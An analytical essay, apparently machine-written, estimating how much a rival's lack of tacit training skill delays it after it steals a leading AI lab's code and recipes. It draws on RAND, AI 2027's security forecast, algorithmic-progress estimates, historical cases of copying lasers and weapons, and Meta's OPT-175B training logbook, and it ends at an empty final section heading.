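# How long uncodified training skill delays a well-resourced AI rival

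## The delay that remains once a rival has the code and recipes

Training a leading AI model takes computing power, data and method. The method covers how to build the network, what text to feed it and in what order, and many smaller settings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND Corporation, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for any technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It distinguishes these insights from model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Copied weights can be run immediately, but someone who copies the method has to train a model first and can then reuse the method for the next one.

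A rival can learn the leader's methods from employees who talk at parties and conferences, or by breaking into the machines that hold its code. Suppose the rival has everything the leader wrote down: the code, the internal documents and the recipe, meaning the full instructions for a training run. Even with roughly the same chips, money, data and trained engineers, it may still need extra time, because the leader's staff never wrote down part of what they know. If working that part out takes a month, the files give the rival nearly all of the leader's advantage, but if it takes two years, the files may be out of date before the rival can use them.

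### Tacit skill and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge in a form that a rival can copy, such as code, configuration files, papers and internal documents. Tacit skill is the uncodified know-how that people and teams have for training large models. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, but almost nobody could write instructions for doing it.

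Some skill goes unrecorded because it is hard to put into words, and some for more mundane reasons. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a paper on using AI to draw knowledge out of specialists, points out that expertise can vanish when its holder leaves an organisation, and that a written account may be out of date by the time colleagues read it. The second problem is probably large in a field where methods change every few months, and the documents a thief finds may describe last year's practice.

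The same item can involve both kinds of knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe can exist at once as code, as documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who takes the code still lacks what the developers know about the recipe but haven't written down.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which deals with getting AI systems to reproduce published research, has a more exact way to say what is missing. It counts a decision as tacit if the paper alone cannot settle it but a researcher with more resources can recover it. It then sorts such decisions by what it takes to recover them, under labels familiar from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how laboratories learned to build a laser:

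- Relational knowledge comes from the code of neighbouring projects. An example is which module the programmers reused and how they adapted it.
- Somatic knowledge comes only from running the code and watching what happens, as when someone judges from the training logs whether an implementation is correct.
- Collective knowledge comes from comparing many groups' implementations. Standard conventions for preparing data are of this kind.

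A rival that holds the leader's own code has most of the relational knowledge, and its trained engineers know the field's common conventions. It still lacks mainly the somatic knowledge, plus any habits peculiar to the leader's teams. The definition also rests on the assumption that a group with enough resources can recover every tacit decision, in which case missing skill delays a rival but never permanently stops it. That assumption is reasonable for a rival with money and chips, though the paper is about reproducing single research papers, a much smaller job than training a leading model.

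### What the skill does in a large training run

A large run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks or months. Engineers follow its progress mainly through the loss curve, a plot of the model's average prediction error as training goes on. A healthy curve falls steeply and then slowly, but real curves wobble and sometimes spike. Some spikes disappear within the hour, while others mark the start of a run that never recovers, and the two kinds can look much alike early on, when stepping in would take little time and computing. It is worse when a bug, such as one in how the program shuffles its data, makes the curve fall smoothly to a slightly higher value than it should have reached, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is wrong. A newcomer with the same code lacks the sense of where the curve should end up that an engineer gets from watching many runs of similar design.

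Engineers then have to decide how to respond. They can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run, and skip the data that came before the spike. They can also lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the model, and carry on. Going back discards work the company has paid for, but waiting may waste more. A recipe can record where the leader went back in its own run, but it cannot cover a spike in the rival's run, which uses different hardware and slightly different data.

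Much of the skill is used before the full-size training run starts. Testing every idea at full size would be too expensive, so researchers try ideas on small models and extrapolate. Some improvements hold up as models grow, others fade, and a few make the larger model worse. Researchers learn which small-scale results to trust by having been wrong before, often through expensive mistakes. A stolen recipe helps a great deal here because the rival inherits the leader's choices. It helps less once the rival has to change something, perhaps because its chips have less memory, and less still with the next model.

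A rival must also keep the machines running. The chips usually work in step, so one slow machine holds up all the others. A dead chip is easy to find, but one that keeps running and returns slightly wrong numbers can spoil days of training before anyone suspects it. A thief can copy the leader's monitoring software, which captures some of what its operators have learned about these problems, but their knowledge of which alarms to ignore is harder to copy.

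A well-resourced rival employs people who do these same jobs on its own training runs, so it lacks only whatever extra experience the leader's staff have. That difference can be small even when a training run requires an enormous amount of skill, so the delay isn't necessarily long.

### Three different counts of months

Writers on AI competition quote many figures in months that often measure different things. Gan (2026) distinguishes two of these measures in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of whether two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. *Calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. *Catch-up time* is how many months the leader could stop advancing and remain ahead.

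The two come apart because a follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through knowledge that reaches it from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Let $a$ be the speed of the follower's own research and $G$ the gap in capability between the two, and let diffusion close a share $\delta$ of that gap each month. The follower then moves at speed $a + \delta G$. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, diffusion shrinks with it, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. With constant research speed the catch-up time works out as

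$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

When a leader halts, a follower that had been keeping pace always needs longer than its lag to catch up if any of its progress came from diffusion. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. Under the formula, catch-up takes twice as long as the lag only if diffusion was supplying about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt.

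Gan also runs a version in which computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. In this version, the catch-up time depends heavily on the kind of follower, even though every follower in the table below starts six months behind.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
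| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

In the bottom row, the follower has the leader's computing power and there is no diffusion. The follower catches up in less time than its lag because it now has more research capacity than the leader had when it did the same work. A calendar lag of six months can therefore mean anything from about four months of safety for the leader to twelve.

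Gan describes the lag and the catch-up time as judgments used for illustration and the diffusion share as an implication of the model, so none of these figures is a measurement. The lag and the catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

*Skill delay*, written $S$ from here on, is the extra time that a well-resourced rival needs, even with the code and recipe, because it lacks the tacit skill. It differs from both quantities above. A follower that trails by six months can have a skill delay of zero if it lacks only chips, or of five months if it has the chips and has read all the documents but still can't get its training runs to work. Gan's model has no separate term for skill delay. Its diffusion rate covers all knowledge that moves from leader to follower, combining files that a spy could copy overnight with judgment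 that takes a team a year to build.

### The accounting

To see where $S$ enters, take a rival that receives the leader's code and recipe today. Call the months it needs to reach the leader's capability $R$:

$$R = A + E + S.$$

Here $A$ is the time to obtain missing resources, and $E$ is the time for engineering and the training run itself, at the pace of a team that already had the skill. Let $N$ be the time the same rival would have needed without the transfer. Then

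$$\text{time saved by transfer} = \max(0,\; N - R).$$

The floor is zero because a rival can ignore what it has stolen and take its own route if following the leader's recipe would take longer.

For a poor rival, the resource term $A$ can be much larger than all the other terms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe has value only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. For a well-resourced rival, $A$ is close to zero by definition. $A$ and $S$ overlap slightly, since a company that hires an experienced engineer from the leader gains both a resource and some skill, but the accounting works as long as that engineer is counted only once.

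The term $E$ has a minimum that knowing a rival's secrets cannot remove. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers companies that instantly know how to reimplement a rival's innovations on the day of release. They would still have to launch a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes "(say) three months", a round number for the sake of argument, and leading laboratories would gain further ground in the meantime. Epoch AI adds that companies also need time to find out what works, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final runs. Some of those experiments search for a recipe that the company does not have, and a transfer would make them unnecessary. Others build the judgment needed to carry out a recipe, and these count toward $S$.

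In an invented example, $N$ is twelve months, $A$ is zero and $E$ is five months. With a skill delay of two months, the rival needs seven months, so the transfer saves it five. With a skill delay of six months, the transfer saves one month. With a delay of seven months or more, the transfer saves no time and does not reduce the leader's lead.

A short skill delay does not by itself make theft valuable. If the method is about to become public, or the rival is close to finding it alone, then $N$ is small and a transfer saves little time even when $S$ is zero. $N$ also includes time spent learning the skill. A rival that works out a method for itself watches runs fail along the way, and by the time it has the recipe it has much of the judgment too. If it receives the recipe instead, it skips those failures and has to do some of the learning afterwards. So $S$ reduces the time saved only because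 the rival would have learned the same skill while searching for the method itself.

### An upper limit from followers who had no recipe

Observing the skill delay $S$ directly would require watching a rival work from stolen files. Outsiders can sometimes observe something close to $N$, because companies match each other's results without access to each other's code. Those cases give a way to put an upper bound on $S$.

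Say a follower matched a capability in nine months without the leader's recipe. Whatever skill the job required, the follower either had at the start or picked up within those nine months. Having the recipe could only have made the job shorter. So $R$ is at most nine months, and since $S$ is one part of $R$, it is at most nine months too. If the engineering and the training run took five of the nine, the limit tightens to four:

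$$S \le N - A - E.$$

This limit applies to another rival only if the follower had no more resources than that rival. Extra chips can substitute for judgment, since a company that has enough chips for ten failed runs does not need to be good at avoiding them. The condition is hard to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost 5.6 million dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out earlier research and trial experiments, while outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over 500 million dollars. DeepSeek could count as a poor follower or a fairly rich one, depending on which figure is used.

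$N$ starts when the follower begins its own attempt, which may be long before the leader releases anything. In that case the time between the two releases is shorter than $N$, and using it in place of $N$ makes the limit on $S$ look tighter than it is.

Even with those matters settled, one weakness of the argument is that it counts only successful followers. A company that tried to match the leader and gave up after two years leaves no catch-up date to record, and it may never announce that it tried. The limit therefore applies to rivals about as capable as the ones that succeeded. A state programme with the same budget but a less experienced team could face a much longer delay.

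Distillation is the other weakness. A developer distils a model by training its own on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gains some results of the leader's skill without acquiring the skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute part of DeepSeek's success to distillation from reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, though they do not say whose models were used. The AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese companies distil from American models, and argues that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones partly because of this. A follower that caught up through distillation shows how fast a rival can move while it can query the leader's model. The same rival might need far longer to match a model that the leader keeps in-house, even if it had the recipe.

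Undetected theft weakens the argument less. If a follower that everyone believes to be independent had in fact stolen the recipe, its working time was $R$ rather than $N$, and $S$ is still no larger than $R$.

### No direct estimate, and many implied ones

A brief search turned up no published estimate that isolates $S$. One may exist, but the works closest to the subject do not contain it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade defences for algorithmic insights into five security levels, but they decline to "assess or quantify the impact of the theft of particular insights" and leave each organisation to decide which of its methods are sensitive. They warn in their report's summary that theft or leakage "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". This warning concerns the time saved by transfer, $N - R$, and they do not derive it from any estimate of the terms.

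Most of the available figures are implied in this way. An author states a lead, a lag or a value in some other unit, and readers have to make assumptions to derive a skill delay from it. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 even though it steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights. The group attributes the lag to American control over advanced chips. If that is right, the three to six months belong to $A$ and to slower research, and the figure is consistent with a skill delay of zero.

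Converting estimates from other units into months is even less useful. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter in an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that coming algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Turning the tenfold figure into months requires a rate of progress, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two. Better algorithms have raised effective computing power about threefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 25 months. If the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used for leading training runs is also counted, effective computing power grows about fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold gain takes about 10 months. Either conversion gives the value of the whole secret to someone who can already use it, which amounts to assuming from the start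 that $S$ is zero.

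## The view that written secrets carry most of the advantage

Aschenbrenner's estimate, made in June 2024, was a forecast of what secrets would be worth a few years later. In Situational Awareness, he starts from a trend in which better methods make training about three times as efficient each year, or about 10 times over two years and 100 times over four. The leading American laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, so he expected them to move years ahead of everyone else unless someone stole those methods. A thief would then gain as much as from a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

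He also expected developers to run short of text to train on. Bigger clusters would then stop helping, and a rival without the new methods would be stuck however many chips it bought. At the time he thought stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the recipe behind it. Because he valued methods so highly, he would also accept security measures that slow research by 10 percent.

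### Small secrets with large effects

A valuable secret could still take years to master. The skill delay $S$ is short only if the secret is also easy to pass on and a competent team can use it almost at once.

Aschenbrenner's evidence for this comes from quantitative trading firms, which make money from statistical patterns in prices. Several people told him that in an hour of conversation they could give a competitor enough information to eliminate their firm's advantage, and he thinks many key AI secrets could be shared in a similarly short conversation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, where he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

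The trading comparison fits in that the competitor already has its own traders and computers, much as a well-resourced AI rival has its own engineers and chips. But a trading firm can lose its edge as soon as a competitor trades on the same pattern, even clumsily, because those trades move the price. An AI rival that learns a secret gains from it only if its own model gets better. So the comparison is good evidence that a valuable secret can be short, but weaker evidence that a rival could use it quickly.

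Published methods support this view better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. When the results are extrapolated to a training run of $10^{23}$ operations, the total efficiency gain since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which spends the same computing budget on a smaller model and more text. A team that already trains language models could learn rebalancing from one sentence and apply it in its next run, so $S$ is close to zero for an insight like this.

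The 20,000-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that stopped at $10^{18}$ operations. Researchers also published both ideas, so the example shows how much a short idea can be worth, but not that today's secrets are similar.

Written records can also replace some judgment, because a company that keeps good notes writes down many of its failed experiments. Suppose an internal document records that a technique helps small models but harms large ones. A thief who reads it can skip the technique without testing it. The files therefore contain some of the leader's experience as well as its methods, which is probably the best reason to expect a short delay.

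### A forecast that counts secrets in kilobytes

Dean (2025) quantifies this view in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast requires a measure of how well a company protects its methods.

Dean takes all the sensitive information that a company produced in the past month, ranks it by usefulness and keeps the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, or roughly 1,600 words of prose or code. He sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the most capable states with up to $1 billion. A company is secure against a class if it has a 95 percent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10, which is about a paragraph.

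Stealing model weights requires moving far more data than stealing written secrets. Dean compares 1 kilobyte a month for secrets with 2 terabytes for weights and describes the difference as around a million times, though his figures give about two billion. A company can make weights much harder to steal by closing the fast outbound internet connections from its data centres, but this doesn't stop someone from photographing a screen or repeating a paragraph in conversation.

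Dean also estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading company have broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. In the forecast, that number rises to 2,000 at the leading American company by the end of 2026, then falls to 100 a year later as the company restricts access. He assumes that about 0.5 percent of these employees leak to China at first, a rate based loosely on spying in the Manhattan Project, and that the share peaks at 1 percent. This gives 5 leakers at the end of 2024 and 20 at the end of 2026.

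Even with these leaks, China stays about six months behind the best American models until early 2027, when it steals the weights. That lag is close to the American lead of six to nine months that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, later estimated in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The lag is much shorter than the lead of years that Aschenbrenner expected.

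The forecast implies that $S$ is at most about six months, although Dean does not say so. A rival that reads the leader's notes within a month or so can start training soon after the leader does, so the training time adds little to the gap. The six-month lag must come from delays in the theft, secrets that the spies miss, a shortage of chips, slower research and missing skill. Dean does not divide the lag among these causes, but $S$ is much less than six months if chips matter as much as the AI Futures Project believes.

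This is only an assumption of the scenario, and the scenario also counts against part of the view. In it, China has spies inside the leading company for more than two years but closes most of the gap only by stealing the weights, so the secrets alone are not enough. Dean also chose the 10 kilobytes as a unit for measuring leaks, and he does not estimate how much of a month's progress they would give a rival.

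### From a computing advantage to months

Suppose a rival has the leader's chips but methods that are ten times less efficient. Stealing the leader's methods would then be worth ten times its computing power. To express this in months, one can ask how long the rival would need to make up the difference through its own research. If its efficiency grows by a factor $r$ each year, it needs

$$M = 12\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

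months to make up an advantage of a factor $k$. The answer depends heavily on $r$, for which researchers have published very different values.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the rate describes | Months to make up 10× | Months to make up 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 25 | 50 |
| 4× | Amodei's figure for the falling cost of a given capability | 20 | 40 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 12 | 24 |
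| 16× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 10 | 20 |
| 60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 7 | 13 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. RAND's threefold rate covers the same years and is probably the same estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists two other estimates that offer some separate support. One is Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and the other is a threefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

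The two fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and measures how fast the computation needed fell. The median across scores is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data is about 60-fold.

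These rates are higher partly because they measure how quickly someone can match a capability that already exists. Unlike a pioneer, a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have heard how the leader did it, and can often train on the outputs of the leader's model. The MIRI figures also include gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

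Flaws in measurement probably explain some of the difference. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more computation when they answer, which a count of training computation leaves out. The method also selects the model trained with the least computation at each score, so one estimate of computing power that is much too low can distort a whole trend. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for individual scores range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

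One reader objected there that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader and the author also made similar forecasts for the following year. The reader's forecast implied that the training computation needed for a fixed score would fall about 13-fold, and the author's implied a 20-fold fall.

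The author's 80 percent interval around that 20-fold figure runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's interval around its tenfold guess runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. Together, these intervals mean a rival could need anywhere from 5 to 40 months to make up a tenfold advantage.

The right rate depends on what the rival can see. If the leader has released its model, the faster rates fit better because the rival can distil from it. If the leader keeps both the model and the method in-house, the rival loses most of that help, and the slower rates are probably closer. A secret therefore delays the rival longer when the model built with it is unreleased than when anyone can query that model.

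None of these conversions includes $S$. Without the stolen method, a rival with enough chips would spend $M$ months on research and then $E$ months on engineering and training, so $N = M + E$. With the method, it needs $R = E + S$ months. The theft therefore saves $M - S$ months, or nothing if $S$ is larger than $M$.

The effect of a skill delay depends on the rate. At the threefold rate, a three-month delay reduces the saving from 25 months to 22, which hardly affects the case for stealing. At the 60-fold rate, it reduces the saving from 7 months to 4. But if catch-up were that fast, the delay would last at most about seven months for a rival as able as the followers in MIRI's data.

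Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 also describes secrets that build up over several years. At the rate of progress he gives, one month of new methods raises efficiency by only about 10 percent. A single break-in gives the rival the advantage built up by that date, but the rival then has to keep stealing to keep pace.

### Skill that comes with the secret

A short secret can still be hard to use. Aschenbrenner himself distinguishes the basic idea behind a breakthrough, which many employees know, from the key implementation details, which he thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know. A rival would mostly learn the idea from party gossip, and although stolen code would also reveal the details, they would be specific to the leader's system. Even Amodei's few lines of code might fail with the rival's different data and hardware, and the rival would then need someone who could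 work out why.

The length of a secret may also be misleading because much of the progress comes from better data. Epoch AI suspects that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the measured efficiency gains. Instructions for producing a dataset might fit into 10 kilobytes, but the rival would still have to produce the dataset itself, which is far larger. Developers spend billions of dollars on data. A rich rival can pay for that work, so most of the resulting delay is due to resources and engineering, and the rest to the judgment needed to tell which data is good.

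Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested whether efficiency differs between developers as much as Aschenbrenner's range suggests. They compared the scores of 809 models released from 2022 to 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of each developer from those of computing power and release date. Computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the top. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, mostly with smaller models, so advantages of more than tenfold do exist.

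The efficiency differences between companies need not come from secrets, however. After the same adjustments, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developers. People at one company presumably share most of their methods, so a gap that large can arise without any secret to steal. The differences between companies also have several causes, including training data, stronger models used as teachers and good engineering. Microsoft was the most efficient, at about 60 times the level of small developers. Its small Phi models are known for their use of synthetic data, so a rival that copied Microsoft's code would get only part of that advantage.

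Employees who remember secrets are also a problem for the argument. Dean counts their memories as another way for a kilobyte of text to leak, and points out that a rival can hire them. But an engineer who can write out a training recipe from memory has usually worked with it, and brings a new employer some tacit skill along with the text.

Situational Awareness reports, citing friends, that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed nearly everyone on the author list of a paper about Google's Gemini model and offered them very senior positions. If a short conversation were enough to learn what they knew, interviewing them would cost less than hiring them. But ByteDance may have just wanted good researchers, so the offers don't show how much of the researchers' value lay in what they could have written down. Still, a rival's progress after such hiring is poor evidence that the written secrets alone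 would have been enough.

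## The view that skill held by people and teams is the real barrier

If engineers know much more than they write down, a rival that steals only the files may struggle for a long time. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a commission that advises the US Congress that China has gained from stealing blueprints, but that stealing the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems helps more. His example is chipmaking machines, which need teams with decades of experience to keep them running. He also lists tacit knowledge for training AI among the things China may want to steal. Seger and colleagues (2023) more mildly claim that tacit knowledge is often helpful and sometimes necessary.

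Lohn gives no figure in months. The evidence for a long delay comes mostly from older technologies, where researchers could see who managed to copy a device and what information those people had.

### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

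Newcomers could read magazine reports, journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Several attempts to build the laser from written sources alone had failed, and nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that got a laser working had all learned from another that already had one, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Even after a visit, their first attempts often failed and they had to go back with more questions. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

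Some of the information was missing on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. A thief with the laboratory's own files would get around this secrecy, so the failures overstate how much of the skill was impossible to write down.

But the builders also left things out because they did not know what mattered. One Canadian scientist realized from previous experience that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought unimportant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the metal had to be cut very precisely, which one group found too difficult. But a second British group had filed its electrodes roughly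 to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Those six months are the study's closest measure of a skill delay. An experienced builder might have built the whole laser in several weeks, so making up for the missing skill took much longer than the work itself.

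Better-equipped laboratories did better, however. In a footnote, Collins says a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. The British laboratory was well ahead of the universities. It had ample resources, so it is a closer match for a well-resourced AI rival than they are. Collins also warns that the TEA laser probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few of the scientists had learned the necessary skills in training.

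*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western scientists did not repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least some of this delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West. But the Western scientists had been trying for only some of those years, so 20 years is much too high an estimate of $S$.

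### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A modern weapon can have hundreds of thousands of parts, compared with the few in a laboratory laser. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that growing complexity has made weapons harder to copy, even for rich countries with good spies.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and $n$ parts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so going from 300 parts to 300,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about a million. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, mainly by building and testing prototypes. In the process they learn which designs will cause trouble, often without being able to explain why. Gilli and Gilli cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge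 is hard to steal when it cannot be written down.

The knowledge is also divided among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. A country that recruited or kidnapped one of them would get only a small part of what the team knew.

According to Gilli and Gilli, copying saves time only if the copier can fairly easily acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and staff, and if the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. They find that Germany, with little more than a decade of experience in building warships, took only three to five years to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906. China spied extensively on the United States, yet its stealth fighter was still inferior to the F-22 twenty years after the programme began.

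Neither figure isolates the skill delay. China's industry could at first produce only old Soviet designs, so the resource term $A$ accounts for much of its twenty years. Another of their examples has the same problem. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union lacked milling machines accurate enough to make them.

China's jet engines are better evidence for missing skill, because money did not solve the problem. Mauro Gilli said in a 2019 interview (Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had worked on these engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why. He added that stolen designs are much better than none, but they may be out of date, omit details or lack instructions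 for fitting the parts together.

The United States even lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material it had previously produced for nuclear warheads. According to Gilli and Gilli, almost all the experts had retired or left by the time it tried to make Fogbank again, and it needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. But few records of the original process existed either, so the United States had lost much of the codified knowledge along with the skill.

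### How far AI training resembles weapons production

A well-resourced AI rival can use foreign methods much more easily than China's aircraft industry could. Gilli and Gilli point out that weapons makers need equipment and experience with little commercial use, such as supersonic wind tunnels and stealth coatings, so a country can't just switch its civilian factories to making fighters. An AI company that already trains large models can put its chips and engineers to work on a stolen method immediately.

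Their point about know-how being spread across many people applies better. Engineers learn to train large models through trial and error, and they divide the work between specialists in data, hardware and training, so a single recruit may be of limited use. However, AI engineers can change employers more easily than weapons engineers can move to a rival country. If Dean is right that about 1,000 people at a leading company could reproduce its insights from memory, the knowledge is also probably less divided than in a fighter programme.

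AI training also tolerates mistakes better. Mauro Gilli cites impurities in turbine blades and variations in the chemistry of rubber seals as examples of tiny errors with catastrophic results. A small error in a training run may only make the model slightly worse, and engineers can return to a checkpoint after a serious one.

Gilli and Gilli argue that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons because it has to work perfectly with the hardware. Their argument applies to some extent to AI training, since a training program also has to work with thousands of chips. They are responding to some scholars who argue that rivals can copy software quickly because it needs little capital or industry. That reason fails for leading AI models, which need enormous computing clusters, although a well-resourced rival already has those.

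### What happened when Meta followed a published recipe

Meta's training of OPT-175B in 2022 shows how much work engineers can still have to do when they have a recipe. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) wanted to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. They largely followed the size and settings that OpenAI had published, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. They did not have OpenAI's internal code, so they started with less than a successful thief would. Meta released its own code and the engineers' logbook.

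The run used 992 chips and had frequent hardware failures. In two months, the engineers restarted it by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. In total, the run restarted about once every 14 hours. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They swapped out more than 100 machines during the run.

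The training itself also became unstable. When the loss diverged, or rose instead of falling, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They noticed that divergence tended to coincide with a sharp rise in the strength of the signals in the network's last layer and with the collapse of the loss scale, a multiplier that stops very small numbers from rounding to zero. When deciding how far back to go, they therefore chose checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the signals would weaken.

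They tried other changes during the run with mixed results:

- Early on, they lowered the cap on the gradient, the signal that tells the program how to adjust the model, from 1.0 to 0.3. This made training more stable.
- They replaced the optimizer, the procedure that carries out those adjustments, with a simpler one. Progress soon stalled and they switched back.
- They reset the loss scale, which helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.
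- They installed a newer version of the training software, which improved both stability and speed.

Meta could not have learned from GPT-3's published settings which of these changes to make. A team that had trained several models of this size might have recognized the problems sooner, and the logbook gives some idea of how much time that could have saved. *OPT-175B*, Lockwood's notes on the logbook, puts the share of time the job was running at 51.7 to 58.9 percent. If this applies to the full two months, Meta lost about 25 to 29 days. Even perfect skill could therefore have saved only about a month, plus the time spent repeating work after returning to earlier checkpoints. An experienced team would also have lost some of those days to broken machines.

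That estimate leaves out the experiments before the final run, where bad judgment may waste more resources. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, research and development can sometimes take ten times the resources of training the final model. Zhang and colleagues did part of this work on small models, such as dropping some collections of text that tended to make a model less than a hundredth of OPT-175B's size, with 1.3 billion parameters, unstable.

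A team that lacks skill may also finish on time with a worse model. Meta's OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three when the prompt contained no worked examples, and it lagged further when the prompt contained some. A lack of skill could explain this, but so could differences in training data or in how Meta ran the tests. Whatever the cause, a rival with a worse model might need a second full training run to catch up, which would add far more than a month.

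Engineers have since written down many of the lessons that Meta learned during the run. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, covers checkpointing, fault-tolerant training and automatic restarts, with advice drawn from runs on the laboratory's supercomputers. Even without a stolen logbook, a newcomer would not need to rediscover all of this.

### How quickly a thief can learn stolen code

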